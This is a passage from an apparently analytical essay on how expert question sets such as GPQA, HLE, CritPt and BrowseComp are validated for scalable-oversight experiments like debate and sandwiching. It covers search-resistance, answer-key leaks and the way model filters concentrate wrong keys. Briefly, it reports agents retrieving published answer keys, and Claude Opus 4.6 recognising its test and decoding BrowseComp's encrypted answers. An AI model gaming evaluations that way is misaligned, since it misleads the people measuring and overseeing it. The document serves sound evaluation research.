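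The gain from the reward shows that some wrong answers in an ordinary survey come from people not trying. But people who had both a whole day and a reward still missed 60% of the questions, even though anyone can look up facts such as the unemployment rate and the length of a senator's term. They did not have to search, and a dollar was evidently not enough to persuade many of them to do so. A question that people answer correctly 40% of the time passes GPQA's rule 65% of the time, so an experimenter who saw only their scores could wrongly conclude that these questions resist search.

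Simple checks catch the participants who make the least effort. Cowley and colleagues recommend including attention checks and some easier questions with clear answers, running pilot studies, and asking participants about their experience of the task. Xu and colleagues added decoy options to their questions and discarded 7.1% of the submissions because workers had chosen a decoy, answered in under a minute or broken the rules on looking things up. Decoys expose people who click at random, but not those who read the question, search for two minutes and guess among the plausible options.

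*DeepFact* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to measuring effort on hard material. PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports. Among the real claims, the researchers hid some that they had altered to include the kinds of errors AI systems make. The specialists' accuracy on these hidden claims showed how well they worked without help under a heavy mental load.

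Someone building a search-resistant set could do the same with questions whose answers a careful person can find in, say, twenty minutes. If searchers solve 80% of these planted questions, a real question whose answer is as easy to find has a 10% chance of passing GPQA's rule. If they solve 40%, that chance rises to 65%, so their failures on the real questions are weak evidence that those questions resist search.

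The most direct check is to repeat the test with better-paid or better-trained searchers. SATA-Bench had a better-paid group, but its job was to check the answer key. Xu and colleagues paid these three experienced annotators at least $35 an hour and required them to spend at least five minutes on each question. The annotators saw the original answer and four models' answers, so their work doesn't show what they could have found for themselves.

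When the test is repeated, new searchers may score higher than the original ones without trying harder, because some questions passed the filter by luck. The repeat therefore needs a control group of new people working under the original conditions. An experimenter could randomly assign others to receive either larger bonuses or search training. If bonuses raise scores above the control group's, the original searchers were probably not trying hard enough. If training raises them, the answers were within reach of people who knew where to look. If neither helps and specialists still do well, the most likely obstacle is a lack of expertise, which is the obstacle an oversight experiment needs its judges to face.

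## Do the questions still resist when the searcher is an AI?

A person's failure to answer a question with a search engine is weak evidence that a search agent, a language model that runs its own web searches and reads the results, will fail too. In the tests described in *LiveBrowseComp*, an agent could take up to 250 steps on one question, and each step could be a search returning ten results or a visit to a whole page. It could also draw on its training, which covers far more subjects than any one person has studied. People solved only 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, while the highest agent score listed in *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is 91.2%.

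Deng and colleagues also explain why a question that looks laborious can be easy for an agent. The writer has one route to the answer in mind, but the searcher needs only the cheapest one. Suppose a question describes a person through eight clues. Any group of clues that fits only one person is enough to identify them, and the others can be ignored. For a searcher who knows nothing about the subject beforehand,

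searches needed ≥ the smallest value, over all such groups of clues, of max(*M*, *d*),

where *M* is the fewest searches that could turn up evidence for every clue in the group, and *d* is the length of the longest chain in which each search needs a name or number from the one before. If one of the eight clues quotes a distinctive sentence from an obituary, both quantities can fall to 1, however elaborate the other seven are. A model that recognizes the person from memory may need no search at all.

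Counting searches doesn't reveal these shortcuts. On one public collection of search questions, an agent's successful runs typically took about 50 searches, but the answer had appeared by the second or third round. In 20% of those runs, the agent named the answer before any retrieved page contained it.

GPQA differs because its questions don't require the solver to track something down. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on it with and without web access, and their scores hardly changed. The questions may well resist search by an AI too, but the models could answer most of them without searching.

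### Testing searchability with a model

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used models to look for searchable questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects. They flagged a question if a model answered it correctly with search but incorrectly without it. The models were search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Perplexity's Sonar. A person then checked each flagged question and removed it if the answer was easy to find on the web.

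The comparison is easy to run and isolates what the web contributes, but its result depends on chance. If a model answers correctly with probability *s* when it can search and *n* when it cannot, one pair of attempts flags the question with probability *s*(1 − *n*).

- A model that finds the answer half the time with search, and never without it, triggers a flag only 50% of the time.
- A model that guesses among five options both times triggers a false alarm 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time, which the human check should catch.
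- A model that knows a fact well enough to answer 90% of the time alone and 95% with search triggers a flag 9.5% of the time, even if anyone could look the fact up in a minute.

HLE's earlier steps, which rejected questions that models could answer, should have removed most questions of the last kind. The test has other gaps that repeated attempts would not close. An answer that takes an agent a hundred pages to find may not look "easily found" to the person checking. A better agent may answer questions that the 2025 models failed both with and without search. If the answer key is wrong, a model that finds the correct answer online gets no credit, so the question goes unflagged.

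Phan and colleagues report that leading models scored about the same on HLE before and after this audit. This is weak evidence that the remaining questions resist search, because removing questions the models already failed could have raised their scores only slightly. The evidence is even weaker if the models had no web access.

Han and colleagues' experiments are more informative. With search, the score of Perplexity's most thorough agent on HLE roughly tripled. When Han and colleagues restricted the agents to pages dated before HLE's release, which should exclude copies of the questions, scores stayed well above those without search. The date filter relied on pages' own metadata and may have let some later pages through, but much of the useful material was probably online before the questions were. That material may have been a formula or definition that the model still had to apply, so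 a gain from search doesn't prove that anyone could look up the answer.

*HyperBrowseComp* is a test of web browsing, so it filtered for the opposite property, removing questions that models could answer without the web.

| Model without the web | Model with the web | HLE's audit | HyperBrowseComp's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Flags the question for a human check | Keeps it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeps it | Keeps it |
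| Right | Right or wrong | Does not flag it | May remove it |

The builders gave 500 questions to seven models with no internet access, and 121 were answered correctly by at least one model. They dropped the 54 that two or more models got right. Of the 67 that only one model got right, they dropped the 23 whose answers were so specific, such as an exact figure, that a lucky guess was unlikely. They kept the other 44, so a model had already answered about a tenth of the final 423 questions correctly. The builders accepted this to avoid discarding hard questions over a single guess.

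The best agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 31.68% on the final set, although it was one of the seven models used for filtering. The filter covers only what those models had learned in training, so later models trained on more text may correctly answer questions that all seven missed.

### Searching or confirming

*LiveBrowseComp* examines whether agents that do well on search questions find the answers or mostly confirm what they already suspect. It first tested models without web access, and the best one answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

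They then gave six models a normally working search tool for a fixed library, but removed every document that supported the right answer. The models averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% with this tool. The model that had scored 44.5% from memory fell to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that the agents depended on finding confirmation and went wrong without it. This is plausible, but the library still contained documents chosen to mislead, which might mislead a careful person too. An agent would also lose points for declining to give an answer it couldn't support, even though an overseer might prefer that it decline.

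The records of the agents' searches support the researchers' interpretation more directly. More than half of the queries were based on something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

LiveBrowseComp's questions depend on recent facts, so models get little help from memory. Without the web, every model scored below 2%. With it, the eleven agents tested scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. Individual agents scored between 14 and 36 points lower than they did on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the agents' lower scores.

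Memory thus accounts for much of the agents' lead over people on BrowseComp, but not all of it. Eight of the eleven agents also beat the human score of 31% on the new questions. The builders kept only questions that three human attempts had failed to answer, but an agent could still often answer them.

### When the agent finds the answer key

An agent can also find the question and its answer online, which Han and colleagues call search-time contamination. They checked whether their three agents had retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions and on 1.9% to 4.2% of attempts at GPQA questions. The agents' written reasoning shows that they sometimes found the published answer and used it instead of the one they had calculated.

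When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, these questions are only 3.4% of HLE, so the overall score would fall by about 0.5 points. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. But blocking one site doesn't remove copies of the questions in papers, blogs and forums.

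Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at the whole web and distinguished three cases: search results that include an address associated with a benchmark, pages that contain a question's wording or source without the answer, and pages that contain both question and answer. They ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found pages with the answer for 24% of the questions. For those questions, its provisional answers were 19% correct just before it found such a page and 79% correct one step later, although the 19% figure counts having no provisional answer as wrong. Seeing the question without the answer did not consistently help.

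Wang and colleagues say that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on a subset of 149 HLE questions. That matches the gap between the agent's score on the whole subset, 24.8%, and its score on the questions where no benchmark-related address turned up, 20.8%. But the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149. If it would have failed all three without those answers, the detected leaks added 3/149, or two percentage points. The rest of the gap could come from a difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions.

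Frequent leaks don't always produce large gains either. For 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. But it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could have helped only a little.

Two corrections to BrowseComp scores show the same thing on harder questions. Anthropic found 11 answers that its Claude Opus 4.6 agents had reached by unintended means. When it blocked the sources and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the same check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got five of 11 right, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

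### What each defence costs

The easiest defence is to publish the questions encoded, with a decoding key, as HyperBrowseComp does. This keeps web scrapers from accidentally collecting the questions in readable form and adds almost no work for legitimate users. HyperBrowseComp acknowledges that encoding won't stop someone who deliberately trains on the test. It may not stop a capable agent either. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model worked out which test it was taking and decoded BrowseComp's answers.

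Keeping questions private is safer. Phan and colleagues held back part of HLE so that a model doing much better on the public questions than on the private ones would arouse suspicion. But outsiders can't check the private answer keys and report errors, the way readers did for HLE's public questions after its release. Other researchers also can't use private questions in their own oversight experiments without the owners' help.

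As new models train on newer text, they can learn the answers to questions about recent facts, so someone has to keep writing new questions. Relying on recent facts also limits the subject matter. LiveBrowseComp draws on records of news events, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes. An obscure match result from last month is hard to find, but a specialist would understand it no better than anyone else, so such questions are a poor substitute for GPQA's in an oversight experiment.

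Questions based on unpublished results avoid that problem, since they can require expertise and no web page contains the answer. HLE accepts questions based on contributors' own research, but Phan and colleagues acknowledge that outside reviewers often have difficulty verifying them from the literature. An expert validator who disagrees with the answer key may have to repeat the research to settle the matter. The protection also ends once the question and its answer go online.

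Another option is to control what the agent can reach. Blocking known sites is easy but incomplete. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent called Valyu, which appeared to search curated sources such as PubMed (an index of biomedical papers), found no leaked MedQA answers. But its leakage rate was 78% on a question set built from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. Chen (2026) also advises against using the live web, because a test's difficulty can change as pages appear and disappear. But someone has to assemble the closed collection, and a question that is hard to answer by searching it may still be easy to look up on the open web.

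### Novices with a language model

In an oversight experiment, the most important searcher is the human judge, who may now have an AI to help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of expert-level biology problems. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Everyone could use the web, and one condition also allowed language models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2025. People in the other condition had to avoid even the AI summaries above Google's search results.

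Ten participants without a science background answered written questions and alternated between the two conditions. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. They worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each, in a single condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

After statistical adjustment, novices without models were right about 5% of the time and those with models over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times as often. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so models improved accuracy, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

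Four of the sets also had scores from experts, who could use the web but not AI. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and might have done better with as much time as the novices had. The result therefore shows that a novice with a chatbot can answer more questions correctly than a specialist with less time, not that the novice knows more biology.

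The models often did better alone than with a novice. About 83% of the novices with models tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred more tended to do better. An overseer needs to be able to verify answers, and these novices seem to have lacked that skill. Even when they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models.

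On HLE, the main exception, novices with models outscored models alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on less structured questions. Leaked answers could also explain the result, because a few participants found HLE questions posted in full online, and the researchers ended that part of the study early.

The results are for questions answered on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in a physical laboratory and warns that strong results on knowledge tests may overstate how much models help with practical work. But the screen-based comparison is the relevant one for oversight experiments that use exam questions.

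A non-expert baseline measured without AI shows what people can find and work out for themselves. It is still the right baseline for asking whether a judge could check an answer without relying on any model, which matters if the available models might all make the same mistake. But it is a poor guide to what a protocol such as debate adds in practice, because a real overseer would usually have an ordinary assistant too. With baselines like those in Zhang and colleagues' study, a protocol that raised judges' scores from 5% to 12% would more than double the AI-free score and still do worse than giving people the models. An experiment therefore needs a condition in which judges have an ordinary assistant, as well as the web-only and protocol conditions.

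Non-experts' scores without AI have also become harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues logged all use of AI models on their own platform, but could not rule out that participants used other models elsewhere. To discourage cheating, they relied partly on hourly pay without bonuses, which also gave participants little reason to try hard. Suppose non-experts would score 34% without AI, GPQA's figure, but secretly copy one answer in ten from a model that is right 95% of the time. Their recorded score would be (0.9 × 34) + (0.1 × 95) = 40.1%, about six points too high.

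## What have later expert question sets done differently?

At least three of four well-known expert question sets that came after GPQA had no non-expert validators. Their builders relied on other evidence that the questions were hard, and mostly wanted to measure and compare AI models.

*SuperGPQA* (2025), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance and two partners, has 26,529 questions in 285 graduate fields, including engineering, agriculture and military science. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. It has 279 questions, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses part of the test to assess an AI model called Beam. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) presented CritPt, a set of 71 physics problems that resemble small research projects, in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and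 colleagues, 2026) describes a two-track set built by OpenAI, whose published items are 100 questions in the style of the science olympiads and 60 research tasks.

The table compares their methods with GPQA's. Model filters here include steps that change questions and not only steps that remove them.

| Set | Expert check | Non-expert check | Model filter | Source of novelty | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
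| GPQA | Two experts answer each question | Three people with web access | None | Specialists write new questions | Four options |
| SuperGPQA | Experts choose the sources and recheck suspicious questions | None | Cuts back questions that models find easy | Little: annotators rewrite textbook and website questions | About ten options |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists write and review the questions | Unclear | Unclear | Virologists' practical knowledge | One or several correct options; most questions have images |
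| CritPt | Physicists review each problem over several rounds | None | None | Authors' unpublished research | Number, formula or code |
| FrontierScience Olympiad | At least one reviewer, then a final group review | None | Changes questions that OpenAI's models solve | Former medallists write new problems | Number, formula or short phrase |
| FrontierScience Research | At least two reviewers, then a final group review | None | Drops or changes tasks that OpenAI's models do well on | Scientists write new tasks from their own fields | Open answer, marked out of ten |

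### Evidence that the questions are hard

SuperGPQA used language models to judge difficulty. Experts (people with a PhD or studying for one) picked questions from textbooks and websites, and students at leading Chinese universities made them multiple-choice. The questions have an average of 9.67 options, so guessing would score about 10%. SuperGPQA then tested several language models on the questions and kept fewer of the ones that were easy for them. The set shares GPQA's name, but there is no evidence that its questions resist web search. A question that a model from early 2025 got wrong can still have its answer in a textbook that anyone can find online.

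FrontierScience also used models to screen questions, and it relied on its question writers' credentials. Forty-two former medallists and national coaches, with 108 medals between them, wrote the Olympiad questions. Forty-five scientists wrote the Research questions, aiming for tasks that would take at least three to five hours. If one of OpenAI's internal models solved a draft Olympiad question, the writer had to change it. Wang and colleagues expect this screening to make the set harder for OpenAI's models than for other companies' models.

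Zhu and colleagues relied on physicists' judgment that each problem was about as hard as a warm-up exercise for a new graduate student. They did not select problems because a particular model had failed them, since they wanted to compare models fairly. They also tried to prevent guessing. Many physics results come out as 0, ½ or π whatever the details of the system, so a model can get them right with bad reasoning. They therefore asked for answers such as long decimals or complicated formulas. When they needed a yes-or-no question, they asked several related ones and required every answer to be right.

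Zhu and colleagues designed CritPt's answers so that nobody could find them by searching, and tested this on GPT-5. The model solved 10.6% of the 70 test problems on average with a tool for running code, and 12.6% when it could also search the web, a gain of seven correct answers in 350 attempts. They take the small gain as confirmation that the problems resist search. However, a model that fails almost nine times in ten may be unable to use the material it finds. A stronger agent, or a physicist from a neighbouring field, might make much better use of the same pages.

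The virology test is one of a family of tests that compare models with human specialists. In another, on human pathogens, expert biologists answered only questions matched to their own specialties. Their wrong answers are more informative as a result, since someone who studies one pathogen may know little about another. According to SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that *Beam Model Technical Report* cites, a score of 31% is above the median for these experts.

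Such a low expert score makes sandwiching difficult, because people who get fewer than a third of the questions right can't reliably check the non-experts' results. An experimenter would have to trust the answer key, but the experts' scores are also weak evidence that the key is correct. GPQA's experts chose the keyed answer 65% of the time, though the formats may differ too much for a direct comparison.

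### Evidence that the answers are right

GPQA's expert validators had to answer each question before they saw the writer's solution. FrontierScience's reviewers instead read the question together with its answer and explanation. If the reviewer and writer could not agree, they dropped the question. CritPt's problems went through at least three rounds of revision, and sometimes ten, before other physicists checked the derivations. A CritPt problem took more than 40 hours of expert work on average, compared with about two for a GPQA question.

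This kind of review is much more thorough than GPQA's single revision, but reviewers start from the author's solution, as in Recchia and colleagues' check of Diamond, so they agree with it more easily. It also produces no figure for expert agreement, which Rein used to estimate GPQA's accuracy ceiling.

SuperGPQA at first let students find their own sources for questions, but experts judged many of the resulting questions too easy or unreliable. Even some experts trusted exercise websites whose answers were wrong. Models often gave the same wrong answers, presumably because they had learned from the same websites. SuperGPQA therefore flagged questions when several models chose the same option and it differed from the answer key. Experts then spent over 30 minutes solving each flagged question again, with unrestricted web access. GPQA's non-experts had searched for about as long, but the purpose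 of their searches was to show that the questions were hard.

Without an accuracy ceiling, it is hard to tell how many of a model's errors come from flawed questions. On SuperGPQA, the best model at release, DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.82%. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the top score in late 2025 as 63.56%. *Scientific Agents* (2026) reports up to 72.2% on a sample of 1,200 questions, but the strongest current models may score higher, since the paper doesn't compare models, only different instructions given to one. The remaining 27.8% could be difficult agriculture and engineering questions or questions with wrong answer keys. The same doubt applies to FrontierScience, where GPT-5.2 had the top initial scores, 77% on the Olympiad track and 25% on the Research track.

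GPT-5 without tools scored 5.7% on CritPt in 2025, and every other model scored 2% or less. The top score on the original problems is now 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2, according to the *CritPt Benchmark* results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. However, in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that outside physicists audited 56 of the 70 test problems and found faults in 21.

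One faulty problem asked for the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins to three decimal places. It didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use for the spins, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Physicists who work on such systems may assume a convention without noticing that the question omits it, so further review by similar people might not have caught the omission.

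The official answers are private, so the auditors derived their own. Artificial Analysis had scored GPT-5.6-Sol at 32.3%. Against the auditors' answers, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 problems with their original wording and 87.5% on the 54 that remained after repairs. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from differences in evaluation, not from badly worded questions.

Some of the difference probably comes from tools. The auditors let the model run code, while Artificial Analysis tests models on the original set without it. Running code nearly doubled GPT-5's score in 2025. Regardless, current models can solve most of the problems once the wording and marking are sound. A revised version of CritPt has since come out.

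### Why the builders dropped the non-expert test

Wang and colleagues are the most explicit about the lack of human scores. They left human testing to future work and suggested that questions this specialized may need several experts from the same specialty to agree on a baseline. This explains why the set has no expert score, but not why it has no non-expert score, since people from other fields are much easier to find.

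Cost is a likely reason, especially for SuperGPQA. If three non-experts spent 35 minutes on each question, as in GPQA, the whole set would take

26,529 × 3 × 35 minutes ≈ 46,400 hours,

or about $4.6 million at $100 an hour. But the builders could have tested a random sample. For 500 questions, the same procedure takes 875 hours and costs $87,500, and it gives the average non-expert score to within a few points. High costs rule out using non-experts to filter every question, but not measuring how well they do.

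Testing CritPt's problems on non-experts would have taken a smaller share of the work than the half it took up in GPQA's plan. Three people spending eight hours each on a problem would add 24 hours to the 40 or more that it took to create. But eight hours may be too short for a fair attempt at a research problem, and a rushed attempt would make the problem seem harder than it is.

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that hard questions cost more to replace as models improve, because fewer people can write them. They assume, rather than derive, that the cost rises increasingly steeply with difficulty. This assumption is consistent with the jump from two hours per question to more than 40. If questions cost more, a team with a fixed budget would have less to spend on non-experts, who contribute nothing to a ranking of models.

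The change of purpose seems to explain the difference better than cost does. Rein and colleagues wanted GPQA for oversight experiments, so they needed people who would fail to answer its questions. *SuperGPQA* compares its question set with others on how well each separates models, how much room the best model has to improve, and how closely scores follow ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' replies. None of these measures depends on whether a person could answer the questions. Zhu and colleagues wanted to know whether models can help physicists, and Wang and colleagues wanted to forecast how much models will speed up science.

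Esposito and Zhang's formula for the value of a question makes the new purpose explicit. They write a question's power to separate models as

*φ*(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*),

where *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* the ability of the leading models and *z* the extent to which models or their developers have already seen or prepared for it. The function *φ* is largest when difficulty and ability are equal. As *c* rises far above *θ*, the value falls towards zero, even if non-experts find the question as hard as ever. This makes sense for a ranking. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses only the 40 hardest of the revised CritPt's 70 problems. A debate experiment has no such reason to drop questions that models find easy.

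### What oversight experiments lose

CritPt problems are worth testing on non-experts, even though most people could not read the notation. The non-experts who matter for oversight are skilled people with tools, and CritPt's published example shows why they might succeed. The task is to find how reliably a small quantum circuit prepares a certain state when its gates sometimes fail. The problem supplies the circuit, the error-detection rules and the probability of each kind of error. Five gates can fail, and each has 16 possible outcomes (no error, or one of 15 errors), so a computer can go through all 16⁵ = 1,048,576 combinations.

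A good programmer who knows little physics might therefore work out the answer after a day of reading. GPT-5 failed all five attempts at this problem without tools, but solved it in four of five when it could run code. Most of the other problems may be much harder to solve this way, but nobody has measured how programmers would do on them.

SuperGPQA is more doubtful still, because its questions came from published sources. Researchers already use it to study oversight. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* draws on SuperGPQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and justifies the choice by saying that leading models' high error rates ensure a realistic gap in ability between the expert models and the judges. High error rates show that the expert models need checking, but not that the judges are any worse at the questions or would fail without help.

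If the judge is a model, the experimenter can easily measure how well it does without a debate by having it answer every question alone. With human judges, this takes many hours of paid searching, which GPQA's non-expert validators had already done. Without that baseline, the experimenter can't tell whether a debate helped a lot or hardly at all, since a judge who scores 75% after a debate might have scored 30% or 70% alone with a browser.

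A control group that searches without a debate would reveal the difference, but having many searchable questions still makes the experiment less sensitive. Suppose judges choose between two answers, and a debate raises their accuracy from 50% to 80% on questions they can't look up. On questions they can look up, they score 95% with or without a debate. If half the questions are searchable, the average gain falls from 30 points to 15, and the experimenter needs roughly four times as many judgments to detect it equally reliably.

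## Does keeping only questions that models fail fill a set with wrong answers?

A model that answers a question correctly is still marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. A filter that keeps only questions models fail therefore keeps nearly every question with a wrong key and discards the sound questions that models can solve. Phan and colleagues used such a filter as the first step in building Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and several groups have since audited the answers.

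### How HLE chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organized the exam. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They had to submit an answer and a written solution with each question.

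Writers first had to try their questions on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If a question asked for an exact answer, every model had to fail. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, because that might be a lucky guess. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, reports more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed this check and went to human reviewers.

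The reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant fields. In the first round, one to three of them commented on each question so that the writer could improve it. In the second round, organizers and expert reviewers approved the best questions. About 6,000 candidate questions remained after the reviews. The public set has 2,500 questions, and others are held back as a private set.

Reviewers mainly judged whether a question followed the guidelines. According to Phan and colleagues, reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. GPQA's expert validators spent about three times as long and had to answer the question themselves. Five minutes is enough to read a graduate-level derivation but often not to test it. The organizers acknowledged this limitation and started a bug bounty after the release for readers to report errors.

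### How the filter concentrates wrong keys

Suppose that writers submit 2,000 questions, that 100 of them (5%) have wrong answer keys, and that models match a wrong key 5% of the time. The filter then removes five of the questions with wrong keys and keeps 95. It also removes however many of the 1,900 sound questions the models can solve.

| Share of sound questions that models solve | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of kept questions with wrong keys |
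|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,900 | 95 | 5% |
| 80% | 380 | 95 | 20% |
| 95% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 99% | 19 | 95 | 83% |

In general, if *f* is the share of submissions with wrong keys, *m* the chance that models match a wrong key and *s* the share of sound questions that models solve, then

share of wrong keys after the filter = *f*(1 − *m*) / (*f*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)).

The number of wrong keys is the same in every row, so the set gets worse even if writers are as careful as before. As models improve, *s* approaches 100% and fewer sound questions pass the filter. Adding models to the filter has the same effect, since one success is enough to reject a question that asks for an exact answer. If six models each solved 40% of the sound questions and their successes were independent, at least one would solve 95%. In practice, models tend to succeed on the same questions, so the figure would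 be lower.

About 19% of the logged attempts to write an HLE question produced one that the models failed. If every attempt had been a separate question, and the two 5% assumptions held, 3,325 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or about 26%, would have had wrong keys. But writers could change a question and try again, so some attempts may have been new versions of the same question. Retrying would leave the 26% unchanged if each new version were as likely to have a wrong key as the last. Versions written to make a model fail are probably more likely to have one. HLE's guidelines encouraged writers to change details such as the number of options when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and each added option could be a second defensible answer.

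The human reviews would have lowered the share of wrong answer keys only if reviewers rejected wrong keys more often than sound ones. If they caught half of the wrong keys and rejected the rest at the same rate as sound ones, the share would fall from 26% to about 15%. If they could not tell wrong keys from sound ones, choosing 2,500 questions from 13,000 would leave the share at 26%.

Keeping only questions that non-experts fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, but it usually concentrates them much less than keeping those that models fail, because non-experts solve fewer of the sound questions. Suppose non-experts can look up a third of the sound questions, which they get right 90% of the time, and have to guess among four options on the rest. If they also match wrong keys 25% of the time, GPQA's rule would raise the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 7%.

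Ansari and colleagues, whose physicists also audited CritPt, took 202 text-only physics questions from HLE and selected the 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong model, had failed on every attempt. The physicists attributed the failure to the question or its key in 86 cases, to the grader (the program or model that marks answers against the key) in four, and to GPT-5.6-Sol in only eight. If someone built a new test from the HLE physics questions that this model always fails, 88% of the items would therefore be flawed.

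### The rarest noble gas

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found many of HLE's biology and chemistry questions puzzling and checked the answers against published research. It reported in July 2025 that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers to text-only questions in the two subjects. The margin covers statistical uncertainty but not the chance that FutureHouse misjudged an answer.

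One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson, an artificial element that researchers first made that year and of which only about five atoms have ever existed. FutureHouse objected that chemists predict oganesson would be a solid and that some doubt it is inert enough to count as noble. It also objected that published tables of the noble gases on Earth, including one from 2002, leave oganesson out.

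A model that answered radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature, would match those tables but be marked wrong. The filter would treat the miss as evidence that the question is hard. The written solution could also persuade a reviewer with five minutes, because oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table and is far rarer than radon. The reviewer would see the problem only by questioning whether oganesson is a gas.

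FutureHouse argued that such questions arose because writers had to defeat the models, which led them to produce trick questions that confused even the people who wrote and reviewed them. This is plausible, but the audit can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the light review. Later checks estimated that a few percent of the items in GPQA's Diamond set are flawed, but that set differs from HLE in both its filter and its review.

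### The HLE team's reply

For its own audits, the HLE team recruited students from top US universities before the release to solve random samples of the questions in full. When a student reported an error, the student, the question's author and the organizers discussed it until they agreed. The first round showed that some kinds of question were often imprecise, such as those that relied on rounded numbers or came from authors with low acceptance rates. The team removed or revised similar questions and audited a new sample. Each round covered 200 questions according to the *Nature* paper, but 300 according to Phan and colleagues' preprint. The final estimate was that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. With 200 questions, chance alone could move that figure by about five points in either direction.

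After FutureHouse's report, the team had several reviewers examine biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. If one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed, the rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. The team argues that a single reviewer often lacks some of the evidence. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer key.

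A small rate of mistaken objections is enough to produce such a gap. Suppose that 18% of questions are flawed, that three reviewers check each question, and that at least one of them objects to every flawed question. If each reviewer also wrongly objects to 3% of the sound questions, about 9% of the sound questions will draw at least one objection. This raises the share of all questions with an objection from 18% to 25%. But a reviewer may also drop a valid objection after discussing it with a confident author, as GPQA's validators may have done, in which case 18% is too low.

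The team also defended answers that the literature does not support, because HLE deliberately includes knowledge from contributors' own experiments. A chemist may know that a textbook reaction fails in practice, and FutureHouse's method would count that answer as wrong. But an outsider can't distinguish this chemist from one who made a mistake in the laboratory. The defence also doesn't apply to the oganesson question, which concerns published facts about the periodic table and the composition of the Earth.

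Another reply concerned multiple-choice questions, some of which ask only for the most plausible option. FutureHouse had questioned one about what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, because it could find no good source for the keyed answer, nectar. According to the written solution, most of the other options involve species from New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies. A solver could therefore eliminate those options, but that would leave fungus as well as nectar. The reviewers' instructions, however, called for an "objectively correct, univocal answer", which is a stricter standard than the most plausible option.

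### Repairing 1,143 questions

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba examined all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and written solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then combined the evidence and accepted 668 items without changes.

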